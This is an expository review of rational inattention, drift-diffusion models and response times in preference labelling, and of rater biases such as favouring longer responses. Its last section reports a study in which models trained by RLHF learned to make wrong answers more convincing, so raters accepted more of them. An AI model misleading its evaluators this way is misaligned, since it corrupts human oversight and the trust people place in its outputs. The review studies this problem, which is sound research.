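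In one experiment, 52 participants decided whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, with both equally likely. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $40. Participants answered 50 questions at each reward level, and one randomly chosen question counted for payment. They were right 67% of the time at 5 points and 75% at 95 points.

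In 2015, Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean showed how to test, without assuming any particular cost, whether a pattern like this fits a theory in which attention is costly. Their test has two conditions, which economists call revealed-preference conditions because they are used to infer from a person's choices what that person must have wanted or known.

One of them, no improving action switches (NIAS), concerns how people use what they have learned. When participants answer "49", that answer should be the best one given how often it turns out to be right. So in the ball task, they must answer "49" more often when there are 49 red balls than when there are 51. Otherwise they would do better by reversing their answers.

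The other condition, no improving attention cycles (NIAC), concerns how people divide their attention between problems. A participant violates it if swapping what they learned in one problem with what they learned in another would raise their total payoff, because that means they put effort in the wrong places. In the ball task, NIAC means that accuracy must not fall as the reward rises.

Some cost of attention would make the choices optimal if and only if they meet both conditions. Averaged over participants, the choices in Dean and Neligh's experiment met both. Individually, 81% of participants showed no significant violation, and most of the rest violated only NIAC. Dean and Neligh acknowledge that the test isn't very demanding, because many theories predict that people don't get worse when the reward rises. Participants can also differ greatly and still pass. Some hardly did better than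 guessing at any reward, and others were almost always right even for 5 points.

A smaller experiment with 28 people provides better evidence that attention itself changes. Participants could take a certain 50 points or choose a second option that, in one version, gave 40 points if there were 49 red balls and 55 if there were 51. Looking closely could gain them at most 5 points. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that gave 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51, which made it worth finding out the number. Participants who found that there were 51 red balls had no use for the new option, but they now knew that the second one was best. When there were 51 red balls, participants chose the second option 56% of the time, up from 28% before the third option was added.

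In rational inattention, adding an option can raise the chance of choosing an existing one, because the default depends on all the options on offer. This can't happen in a model with fixed attention or in the plain Bradley–Terry model extended to three options, where a new option can only take choices away from the existing ones.

### Where the Shannon cost fails

Modelling the cost of attention as mutual information multiplied by a single parameter, κ, gives much more exact predictions than assuming only that attention has some cost, but several of those exact predictions are wrong.

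Accuracy rises more slowly with the reward than the Shannon cost predicts. Participants were right 67% of the time for 5 points, which implies that κ is about 7 points. With that κ, accuracy should exceed 99% at 40 points, but it reached only 71%. The 75% accuracy at the highest reward implies a κ of about 85. Averaging over people with different costs can make accuracy seem to rise more slowly, so Dean and Neligh also compared each person's accuracy at different rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly less than the Shannon cost predicts, and in 8 it rose significantly more. A cost function with a second parameter, which controls how quickly accuracy responds to incentives, fitted the data better.

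The payoffs could be part of the problem, because people may want to be right even when the prize is small. If being right were worth an extra 145 points to the average participant (about 29 cents a question when only one of 200 counts) and κ were about 214, the Shannon rule would give accuracies of 67%, 70%, 73% and 75% at the four rewards. The participants' accuracies were 67%, 71%, 72% and 75%. Two adjustable numbers can easily fit four averages, so this match is not good evidence for the Shannon cost, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on knowing what people get out of a correct answer.

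The Shannon cost also fails to account for similarity, and an unmeasured payoff can't explain this failure. The cost is based on mutual information, which depends on how closely the choice follows the facts and ignores how alike the facts look. Telling 49 red balls from 51 should therefore be as hard as telling 10 from 90. To test this, Dean and Neligh varied the number of red balls and paid $10 for correctly saying whether it was above or below the midpoint. Because the payoff was the same, the Shannon cost implies equal accuracy near the midpoint and far from it. But among 23 participants, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from the midpoint.

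The prediction held up better in a version with letters, in which 24 other participants looked for the most common letter in a grid and said whether it came before or after N in the alphabet. Their accuracy didn't depend on how far the letter was from N. M and B are about equally easy to recognise, while 49 balls look very much like 51. So if the second prediction in the list above holds for raters, it may be because large differences are worth more to them, or just because those differences are easier to see.

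The remaining experiment resembles the example with the longer response. Dean and Neligh told 54 participants that one answer was correct with a probability of 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%. They used each person's accuracy at 50% to work out when that person should stop looking and always give the likelier answer. Only 27% to 35% of the people who should have stopped looking always gave the likelier answer, compared with 0% to 13% of those who should have kept looking.

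The rest looked even though the theory predicts they wouldn't. When the likely answer had an 85% chance of being correct, the average participant found the unlikely answer about half of the time when it was correct, but also gave it wrongly so often that overall accuracy was about 85%, the same as for someone who never looked. The prediction that people stop reading entirely is therefore only partly right. Dean and Neligh think their test may understate the theory's success, because a person whose effort varies from screen to screen will sometimes find one that is easy to check.

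### A newer test with cash bonuses

Dasaratha and He (2026), in *Attention and Social Learning*, ran a similar task online with 600 people from Prolific. Each person judged whether orange or purple balls were in the majority in 20 grids of 225 balls. The split was always 115 to 110. Half earned $1.25 for each correct answer and half earned $0.05. The higher-paid group was correct 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the lower-paid group, and spent about 12 seconds longer on each grid.

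Accuracy rose with the bonus, as costly attention predicts, and random assignment makes it clear that the bonus caused the difference. But a bonus 25 times as large raised accuracy by only 6 percentage points. As in Dean and Neligh's experiment, the Shannon cost with a single κ would have predicted almost perfect accuracy at the higher rate. The group on 5 cents still scored well above chance and spent around 20 seconds on an average grid, though the bonus could hardly have been their main reason.

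Another part of the experiment is evidence against a wider class of theories. Another 393 people looked at a grid, knowing they would then see an earlier participant's answer before giving their final answer. Dasaratha and He prove that, under a broad family of attention costs, people should either look carefully and ignore the other answer, or not look and copy it. The family includes the Shannon cost and a common form of the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up over time until the person decides. People should also look at least as carefully when the other person had less reason to be accurate.

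Participants did neither, and instead combined their own look at the grid with the other person's answer. They spent slightly less time on the grid when the other person came from the 5-cent group. Among those who had spent at least 10 seconds on the grid, 20% changed their answer when the other person disagreed, which they shouldn't have done if their own look had been worth the effort. Practice pay may complicate the comparison between the two groups. Participants who saw answers from the 5-cent group had themselves just done two practice grids for 5 cents each, and this may have set their pace, although the final answer was worth $0.50 to everyone. But this wouldn't explain why people combined the two sources.

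The results of these tests are consistent with the general idea that attention is costly. People look harder when more depends on it, and NIAS and NIAC mostly hold. The evidence is weaker that people choose the best possible amount and kind of attention.

### Is the amount of attention fixed?

In Sims's original version, people have a fixed capacity for attention, written as a limit on mutual information (I ≤ C), and can only decide what to use it on. Matějka and McKay's version has no limit, but each unit of attention is subtracted from the benefit of the choice. Maćkowiak and colleagues explain that both versions lead to the same logistic rule for a single decision taken alone. In the fixed-capacity version, κ stands for how much the person would gain from a little more capacity.

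The two versions give different results when the value of a correct label or the odds change. With even odds and κ = 1, the rater is right 73% of the time and uses 0.11 units of information. If a correct label becomes worth 2 instead of 1, a rater who chooses how much attention to give raises accuracy to 88%, while a rater with a fixed capacity of 0.11 units stays at 73%. If instead the longer response becomes better in 70% of pairs, the first rater reads less and stays at 73%. The rater with a fixed capacity gains nothing by reading less, so they keep using all 0.11 units and reach 80%. The first rater may also stop reading altogether in some cases, which the rater with a fixed capacity never does.

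*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to test whether capacity is fixed. If it is, a person could have learned for a small reward whatever they learned for a large one, so using what they learned on one problem should never improve their results on another. This condition, called "no improving switches", is stricter than NIAS and NIAC together.

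In Dean and Neligh's ball task, participants earned an average of 3.34 points per question when a correct answer was worth 5 points. They would have earned 0.21 more with the accuracy they showed when it was worth 40. This rules out a fixed capacity for attention, since they could evidently have done better. NIAC considers swapping the two accuracy levels in both directions. With their 5-point accuracy on the 40-point questions, participants would have lost about 1.6 points per question, far more than the 0.21 they would have gained at 5 points, so their allocation of effort makes sense if attention takes effort.

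Caplin and colleagues applied the condition to five tasks from earlier experiments:

| Task | Response to higher rewards | Fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Are 49 or 51 of 100 balls red? | Accuracy rises from 67% to 75% | Rejected |
| Are there more seven-sided or nine-sided shapes? | Accuracy rises from 63% to 68% | Rejected |
| How many dots are there, from 38 to 42? | Accuracy rises by about 24 percentage points | Rejected |
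| Are three or four of seven equations correct? | Accuracy rises from 83% to 84% | Not rejected |
| How wide is this angle, from 35 to 55 degrees? | Hardly any change | Not rejected |

The last two results don't show that capacity is fixed. In the equation task, participants already did well at the lower reward, and there were only two rewards to compare. In the angle task, extra effort probably didn't help much, since people can recount dots but can't measure an angle by staring at it for longer. Caplin and colleagues suggest that a fixed capacity describes people well when further effort brings little or nothing.

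Raters face both kinds of task, often within one comparison. Checking a calculation or a quotation is like counting dots, because more time gives a better answer. Deciding which of two poems has the better ending may be closer to judging an angle. If the analogy holds, higher stakes should make raters catch more factual errors but barely change their judgements of style. Other cases fall in between. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that each further unit of attention may take more effort as people tire, so a rater late in a long session could behave almost as if their capacity were fixed.

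### From counting balls to judging prose

The participants in these experiments knew what a correct answer was worth, and the experimenters knew which answer was correct. Ordinary preference labelling usually has no correct answer on record, so nobody can pay a rater for finding it. Taken literally, the theory then predicts that a rater who cares only about such a payment reads nothing and picks whichever response is quickest to click. Yet the raters whom de Langis and colleagues tracked dwelt on more than half the words. They must have had some other reason to read, such as interest, pride in doing the job properly or fear of losing access to future work.

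These motives make the theory hard to apply. The choice rule depends only on the payoff difference divided by κ, so a rater who cares little about being right can give the same labels as one who cares but finds the pair hard to judge. The motives may also conflict with what the developer wants. A rater who mainly worries about having work rejected will look for faults that a reviewer would notice, and Δ in that rater's choice rule is then something other than the difference in value between the responses.

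Testing either of Caplin and Dean's conditions requires the researcher to know how often each choice was right. Researchers could test them on comparisons with a planted error, or on questions with a settled answer, by offering different rewards for a correct label. They can't do this for comparisons that rest on taste, because they have nothing to check the labels against.

A screen of balls is also easy to sample, because every ball counts equally and half of them give a fair idea of the rest. In a written answer, one sentence can outweigh all the others, and the rater doesn't know in advance where it is. The Shannon cost leaves out the effort of searching for that sentence. It assumes that the rater can get an answer to any question about the text, including "Which response is better?", and that only the information in the answer counts toward the cost. The answer to that question carries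 at most one bit, whether the responses are two lines or forty pages long. With the same κ, stakes and expectations, the model therefore predicts equal accuracy at both lengths. A modeller can assign a higher κ to the forty-page responses, as Xing's version allows, but this describes the difficulty of long responses without explaining it.

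## What does the time a rater takes reveal?

Websites can record, at no extra cost, how long a rater takes to answer. This time might show how strongly the rater preferred the chosen response, because people tend to choose quickly when they much prefer one option and slowly when they like two options about equally. It might also show how much attention the rater paid. These two uses conflict, since a rater can answer quickly either because the better response was obvious or because they didn't read the responses.

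### How evidence becomes a choice

Most work on response time uses the drift-diffusion model, which goes back to a 1978 paper on memory by the psychologist Roger Ratcliff. In its simplest version, a rater comparing responses A and B goes through four steps:

1. The rater takes in the two responses. The model calls this the non-decision time.
2. The rater starts to collect evidence, with a running total of zero. Evidence for A raises the total, and evidence for B lowers it.
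3. The total drifts at a steady rate, v, with random noise on top. After t units of time it equals vt plus noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of t.
4. The rater chooses A when the total reaches a, or B when it reaches −a.

The drift, v, stands for how clearly the evidence favours one response, and most researchers set it equal to the value difference. The boundary, a, stands for how cautious the rater is. Under these assumptions, the chance of choosing A is

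P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with an attention multiplier of 2a if v is the value difference. The mean time from the start of step 2 to the choice is

mean time = (a/v) tanh(av)

or a² when v is 0. Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(av). Dividing the average choice by the mean time therefore leaves v/a, the strength of the preference relative to the rater's caution.

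When the rater stops, the total is either a or −a, so its average is a times the average choice. The noise averages out to zero, so the average total also equals v times the mean time. Setting these equal shows that the average choice divided by the mean time is v/a.

With a boundary of 1, the model gives these values:

| Drift (v) | How often the rater chooses A | Average choice | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
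| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The time a rater takes reveals more than the choice does when the preference is strong, but less when it is weak. When the drift rises from 0 to 0.5, the rater's choices change a lot but the mean time falls by only 8%. When it rises from 2 to 4, the choices hardly change but the mean time halves. But the time for a single answer varies widely around the mean. At a drift of 0, the standard deviation is 0.82, almost as large as the mean.

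Response times can also distinguish two raters whose labels look the same. A rater with a boundary of 1 and a drift of 0.5 chooses the better response 73% of the time, and so does a rater with a boundary of 0.5 and a drift of 1. But the second rater takes only a quarter as long (0.23 against 0.92), because they get clearer evidence and need less of it before choosing.

The boundary links this model to the effort that attention takes. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, describe the drift-diffusion model as a person learning from noisy signals who has to decide when to stop, because waiting is a burden. A rater with more at stake should then set a higher boundary and so answer more slowly and more accurately. The better-paid participants in Dasaratha and He's experiment were both slower and more accurate.

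### Choosing between tilted bars

To measure how much response time reveals, researchers need a task in which they know the true difference between the options. Xing reanalysed data from one such task, run by Tavares and colleagues, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer in angle to a target. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the difference in quality between the bars, which ranged from zero to three steps.

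Mean response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference, which was three steps. The drift-diffusion model fits these figures reasonably well, although this is a rough check because it treats 25 people as one. Across all participants, the log odds of choosing the better bar rose by 1.14 for each step of difference. From this, the model predicts that decision time should fall by about 45% between no difference and three steps. Response time fell by 36%, which matches the prediction if about 0.4 seconds of each answer was non-decision time.

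Participants differed greatly in how well they could tell the bars apart. With each step of difference between the bars, the log odds of choosing the better one rose by 0.45 for the least sensitive person and 2.70 for the most sensitive. At a difference of one step, the first would choose correctly 61% of the time and the second 94%. Xing treats this sixfold range as variation in the attention multiplier, but the range also includes differences in effort and eyesight.

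Xing also measured how much information a single answer gives. The choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was better, but only 0.0001 bits about how much better. The better bar was equally likely to be on either side, so a choice of the left bar was as likely to come from a small difference as from a large one. Response time carried far more information about the size of the difference, but still only 0.035 bits. Even if the information from separate answers simply added up, it would take 29 timed answers to get one bit.

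Xing concludes that developers can use response time to tell a near-tie from a large difference that raters have failed to resolve. The results with bars don't support this, because larger differences between the bars were also easier to see. If a rater overlooks a serious error in one of two reports, the error adds nothing to the evidence, so the drift is close to zero. The model then predicts an even split and slow answers, as it does for two equally good reports. Response time can help to distinguish a hasty rater from one who finds the pair difficult, but in this model it can't show why the pair is difficult.

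### Does looking at a response favour it?

In 2010 Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel proposed a version of the model in which the drift depends on where the person is looking. The person gives full weight to the option they are looking at and discounts the other by a factor θ between 0 and 1. Leaving out a scaling constant, the drift is

while looking at A: r(A) − θ r(B)

while looking at B: θ r(A) − r(B)

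If A is worth 3, B is worth 2 and θ is 0.3, the drift is 2.4 towards A while the person looks at A, and 1.1 towards B while they look at B. A person who divides their time equally will usually choose A. But if they spend about 69% of the time on B, the two drifts cancel out, and they are as likely to choose B as A.

This version is hard to apply to reward models. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the Bradley–Terry model's predictions, but here it changes how much looking at a response affects the choice. If A and B are both worth −2, looking at A moves the person towards choosing B. A rater who is mainly searching for faults might turn against whichever response they examine longer in this way.

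In the data on tilted bars, people tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. Xing found that, for a given difference in quality, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other went with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, about 80% of the effect of one step in quality.

Researchers disagree about whether looking at an option influences the choice or results from it, and Xing notes that both could be happening. An experimenter could test this by controlling how long people see each option. With text, though, a rater who sees one response for longer also learns more about it, so if they then prefer it, the cause could be either the extra looking or what they read.

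### Training on response times

Since 2024, several groups have designed methods that learn rewards from labels and response times together. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a program that tries to find the option a person likes best using a limited amount of that person's time. In this linear bandit problem, each option's value is a weighted sum of its features. For each pair of options it asks about, the program divides the average choice by the mean response time, then estimates the weights by linear regression.

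Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product. The choices are nearly all the same, but a customer who hesitates before skipping a product probably dislikes it less than one who skips it at once. They found that response times helped most when preferences were strong, as the drift-diffusion model predicts.

To calculate a mean time for a pair, the program has to ask about it more than once, and developers typically collect only one comparison per pair when training reward models. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, instead predict the mean time for each pair. The difficulty is that errors in the prediction can distort the rewards. With a boundary of 1, their method minimises the average of

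(c − (T − t) r₀ − r t)²

where c is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the recorded time, t is the predicted mean time, r is the reward difference to be learned, and r₀ is a rough estimate of it from labels alone. If t is too high, the part with r₀ and the part with r change in opposite directions. They almost cancel out as long as r₀ is close to r, so small errors in t do little harm.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption, relying only on the order of the times within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same rater. If a rater answers four comparisons in 1.2, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.3 seconds, it trains the reward model to give the first comparison the largest reward difference and the last the smallest. It doesn't matter if another rater takes twice as long over everything. When a group contains one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry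 training.

Echenique and colleagues address a different problem, finding the average preference of raters who disagree. Suppose all raters have a boundary of 1, and 70 in 100 slightly prefer A (drift 0.5) while the other 30 strongly prefer B (drift −2). The average drift is −0.25, in favour of B, but about 52% of the labels favour A. The stronger preference shows up in the response times, which average 0.65 units for B labels and 0.92 for A labels. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time that makes the weighted average of the choices equal the average drift. They don't need to know which rater gave which label, but they assume all raters have the same boundary.

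Most tests of these methods used simulated times:

| Method | Source of the times | What was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Simulated, using models fitted to individual people | Options from three earlier choice experiments | Fewer mistakes in finding the best option |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Simulated | Artificial items and generated images | More accurate rewards; in one artificial test, choices based on them lost 14% to 20% less value |
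| Kaufmann and colleagues | Simulated | Artificial items | Same accuracy as Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% of the data |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Responses from language models | Poor |
| Echenique and colleagues | Simulated | Artificial items | Error kept falling with more data, while Bradley–Terry's levelled off |
| Echenique and colleagues | 98 people | A smaller sum of money now or a larger one later | Slightly closer to the average preference than Bradley–Terry |

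The simulations show what response times would add if raters behaved like the model. Sawarni and colleagues, for example, generated their times with the same drift-diffusion model that their method assumes. Kaufmann and colleagues set a harder test by using two different models of choice and making some simulated raters slower than others, but neither study simulated raters who get bored or skip part of the text.

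Echenique and colleagues' result with human response times is encouraging but small. They had 13,793 choices and compared the direction of each estimate with the average of the estimates for individual participants. With 5,000 choices, their estimate was about 4 degrees from that average, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for Bradley–Terry.

Only one test in the table used response times from real people judging text from language models. Kaufmann and colleagues took the labels from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses, with four judging each pair. Ranking the comparisons by response time gave poor results. Ranking them by how many of the four raters agreed worked much better, improving the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. Using raters' own reports of whether their preference was clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which was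 not statistically significant.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the way the labels were collected may have hidden the signal. MultiPref's raters also had to report how strong their preference was, judge separate qualities such as truthfulness and justify their answers, all of which added to the recorded time. A simpler form might give better results. According to Echenique and colleagues, the standard datasets don't record response times, so few would allow such a test.

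Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) make a stronger claim for response time in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. Their model must predict a new rater's next choice from a few of that rater's earlier comparisons, without further training. They argue that this is impossible from labels alone, even with unlimited data, and that response times make it possible. However, their proof covers only a simplified single-layer model that combines the labels linearly. Under their assumptions, standard logistic regression could learn the new rater's preferences from labels alone, given enough varied comparisons. They also report better predictions with response times on simulated data and on data from human decisions.

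### What a fast answer can mean

All these methods treat a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference, but a low boundary also makes answers fast. A rater with a boundary of 1 and a drift of 4 takes 0.25 units of time on average and is almost always right. A rater with a boundary of 0.5 and a drift of 0, who gets no evidence for either answer, takes the same time on average but is right half the time. A method that uses the same boundary for both will count the second rater's guesses as strong preferences.

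Very fast answers are a particular problem for the method of Echenique and colleagues. With a boundary of 1, their formula gives an answer after 0.1 units of time about nine times the weight of an answer after 0.5. They also estimate the boundary mainly from the fastest answers. Raters who click at random add a lot of noise, but their errors cancel out on average if the boundary estimate is right. The errors don't cancel out if raters quickly click on the longer response each time.

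Long responses also make the recorded time hard to interpret, because most of it is reading time. At the speeds that de Langis and colleagues recorded, two responses of average length take about a minute and a half to read. With the tilted bars, the easiest choices were only 0.8 seconds faster than the hardest, which is enough time to read two or three words. Decision times for text probably vary more, but a small difference in response length could still hide much of that variation.

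Reading also supplies evidence unevenly, whereas the drift-diffusion model assumes a steady rate. Suppose a response recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. A rater may reject it within seconds if the mistake is in the first line, but may need several minutes if it is in the last paragraph. The value difference is the same, but the response times suggest a strong preference in the first case and a weak one in the second. Similarly, a rater who spends ten minutes finding out that a quotation is invented may end up with a very strong preference, but the long response time will make it look weak.

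The simplest remedy is to subtract the non-decision time. This made little difference in simulations by Li and colleagues, but they assumed that each person's non-decision time was the same for every pair. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that non-decision time may depend on the text. They prove that a small error in it has an even smaller effect on the learned rewards, but the error may not be small when reading takes minutes.

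Another option is to adjust for length, for example by using time per word. This would keep the link between slow reading and disagreement that de Langis and colleagues found. But a rater who skips half of the text also has a low time per word, so adjusting only for length will still make skipping look like a strong preference.

Comparing response times only within each rater removes lasting differences in speed between raters, so slow readers don't appear to have weaker preferences than fast ones. It doesn't help when the same rater works carefully on some pairs and carelessly on others. If a rater usually takes 90 seconds but clicks through one comparison in five seconds, ResponseRank treats that careless answer as the rater's strongest preference and trains the reward model as if the two responses were very different. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that grouping comparisons by session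 or by the complexity of the text could also help. It is unclear which grouping failed on MultiPref, because they report grouping response times by rater in the text of their paper but using eight groups based on length in a figure caption.

Li and colleagues point out that crowdworkers' focus can vary and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable response times. Eye tracking would identify raters who answered without looking at one of the responses. It wouldn't always show whether a rater was paying attention, because someone who stops reading after two lines may have lost interest or found a mistake serious enough to decide the comparison.

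Comparisons with a known correct answer can help show why a rater answered quickly. If the rater's fast answers are right at least as often as the slow ones, the rater was probably fast because those pairs were easy. If the fast answers are right only about half the time, the rater was probably guessing. This check works for a rater's answers as a group, but it can't show whether any single fast answer was careless.

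## What mistakes do raters make when they save effort?

When tired raters guess, their errors are random and favour neither response, so over many labels they cancel out and only weaken the signal. If raters instead pick whichever response is longer, their errors all favour longer responses. Collecting more labels from these raters only makes the mistaken preference look better established.

Suppose a careful rater chooses the better response 80% of the time, and the longer response is better in half of all pairs. Two other raters are just as accurate when they concentrate, but each loses concentration on 30% of pairs. When that happens, one guesses and the other picks the longer response.

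| What the rater does when not concentrating | Accuracy when the longer response is better | Accuracy when the shorter response is better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Picks the longer response | 86% | 56% | 71% |

A developer who checks only average accuracy can't tell these raters apart. The developer would have to check accuracy separately on the pairs where the shorter response is better.

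Majority voting, a common safeguard against careless raters, can make errors worse when raters share a bias. When two responses are equally good, a rater who falls back on length picks the longer one 65% of the time. If three such raters vote independently, the majority picks the longer one 72% of the time.

People can also err in the same direction without a cue as visible as length. Horter and colleagues give the example of the Linda problem, in which people read that Linda studied philosophy and cares deeply about discrimination. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If two model responses gave these two answers, most raters would probably prefer the wrong one.

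### When the longer response wins

Some early evidence about length came from trained models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) rewarded a language model only for how close its answers came to a target length. On one dataset, these answers beat the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the reward came from a model trained on raters' labels. But AI models judged these comparisons, so the result is weak evidence about what people prefer.

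In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model respond to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting advice to a client, with instructions to produce work of excellent, good or intermediate quality. Across 1,530 comparisons, lawyers chose the document of higher intended quality about 67% of the time. That document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the lawyers could have been responding to quality or to length.

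To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the lower-quality document so that it was longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons with the new versions. They chose the excellent document in 43.7% of these pairs, down from 70.3% before the change. Because so few lawyers took part, the size of this drop is uncertain: about 27 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 to 41.

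Yang and colleagues estimate how much of the original result came from length by assuming that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. If Q is the advantage from everything except length and L is the advantage from length, then

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

This gives an L of 13.3 percentage points and a Q of 7.0. About two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was therefore associated with length. If the documents had been equally long, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time.

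Two-thirds of their success was not necessarily a mistake, because a longer legal document may cover more exceptions, and the model may have added useful analysis when it had more space. If the rewriting improved the weaker documents, some lawyers were right to change their choice. If it only added padding, the true effect of length is at least as large as the estimate.

The lawyers' speed suggests that they took shortcuts. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, and each lawyer compared the same three documents in three pairs, so they spent roughly six minutes on all three. At the reading speeds that de Langis and colleagues recorded, a person can read about 1,100 words in six minutes. Judging by the differences in word count, the longest document alone was often longer than that. Yang and colleagues also suggest that comparisons may have been quick partly because lawyers favoured the longer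 document.

In the original comparisons, the lawyers did about equally well whether the documents differed by a few dozen words or by more than a thousand. They may have noticed which document was longer without caring by how much. By contrast, the raters in *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, tended to favour the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither preference was strong. The responses also differed in quality, so length itself may not have caused these choices.

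### When length is a fair sign of quality

A longer response is often better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people usually rate a thorough explanation with supporting evidence above a brief, vague one, and that some users ask for a long answer. A rater who prefers the longer response in these cases is following the prompt. In other cases there is no correct answer. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, Maehigashi and Yamada asked people to choose a route with advice from an AI system. People accepted the advice more often when its explanation, written in Japanese, had 300 or 1,000 characters than when it had 50. The choice of route was a matter of taste, so we can't tell whether they accepted the advice too often.

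*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a good way to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. A judge compares a response with a copy that contains extra filler, then compares a complete response with a shortened one. A judge who goes by length alone picks the longer version both times, while one who goes by quality rejects the filler or calls a tie, but still picks the complete response. The study tested five AI judges. One of them, a Claude model, slightly preferred the versions without filler and picked the complete response 96% of the time. Having human raters judge the same pairs would show whether they prefer length itself or completeness.

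Longer explanations don't always make errors harder to notice. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 questions from a critical-thinking test, each with an AI answer. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion, and participants judged whether the answer was correct. In seven of the answers, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the analysis intact.

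Participants recognised correct answers as correct 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the answer's length. They caught an estimated 25% of the errors in the shortest third of answers, 54% in the middle third and 31% in the longest third. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length explanations may be best for finding errors.

The evidence for this is thin. There were only seven wrong answers, or just over two per length group on average, so one unusually easy question could have produced the peak in the middle. The confidence intervals are also wide, at 13% to 42% for short answers and 36% to 71% for medium ones. The longest answer had only 150 words, so we can't learn much from the study about long documents. The more striking result is that people accepted most of the wrong short and long answers, even though the conclusion didn't fit the analysis just above it. Guessing would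 have caught half of them. Participants did worse because they leaned towards believing whatever the AI concluded.

### Format and position

Format can mislead raters by making a response look easier to check than it is. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve 27 problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning, and present its work in six formats, including a plain series of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a list of smaller problems. They kept only problems that GPT-5 got right in every format, so no format had an advantage in accuracy. They then planted a single error in each of 42 solutions.

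The 50 participants preferred the formats with plans and smaller problems, but they were better at finding and locating errors in the plain steps. In the formats they preferred, they more often flagged correct solutions as wrong. They also placed high trust in those formats, despite being less willing to check them. A rater choosing the better response might therefore reward the format they check less well.

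However, the errors came from only nine problems, and not every format contained the same errors. In the three factual problems, Lim and colleagues planted errors in only two formats, the list of smaller problems and one based on a reusable template. The combined results for all tasks could therefore mix the effect of a format with the difficulty of checking facts, so they also report each type of problem separately.

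A habit of favouring the response on the left, or the one shown first, does much less harm if the data collector randomises the order. Suppose the better response has an advantage of 1 in log odds, and raters add 0.5 for whichever response is on the left. The better response then wins 82% of the time on the left and 62% on the right, for an average of 72%, compared with 73% without the habit. Randomising the order turns a systematic error into a small random one. Adding 0.5 for the longer response would not average out in the same way, because a response's length doesn't depend on its position.

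The human raters in *Cheems* showed no significant preference for either position, while GPT-4o tended to favour the response shown later. A small preference in the human raters could still have gone undetected. Collectors can measure it with little effort by showing the same pair in opposite orders to two groups of raters, because response quality is then the same for both groups.

### Convincing errors under a time limit

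It is difficult to change the tone of a text without changing anything else. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) used a language model to write neutral, somewhat persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations of its predictions, and the extremely persuasive ones also contained exaggerated and manipulative language.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how convincing a model's wrong answers became after training, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, 35 people saw a question about a passage, two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. These raters judged one output at a time,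 so their answers aren't preference labels, but like preference raters, they had to decide how much to check.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 3,700 words. At the speeds de Langis and colleagues recorded, a rater could read about 570 words in three minutes. Most raters would therefore have had to search for the relevant part or trust the model's argument.

Wen and colleagues trained the models in three ways. For the reading task, the reward came either from a model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments or from one trained on comparisons by users of a public chatbot site. For the programming task, they rewarded the model if its program passed two easy tests.

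| Task and source of the reward | Raters' errors, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot comparisons | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
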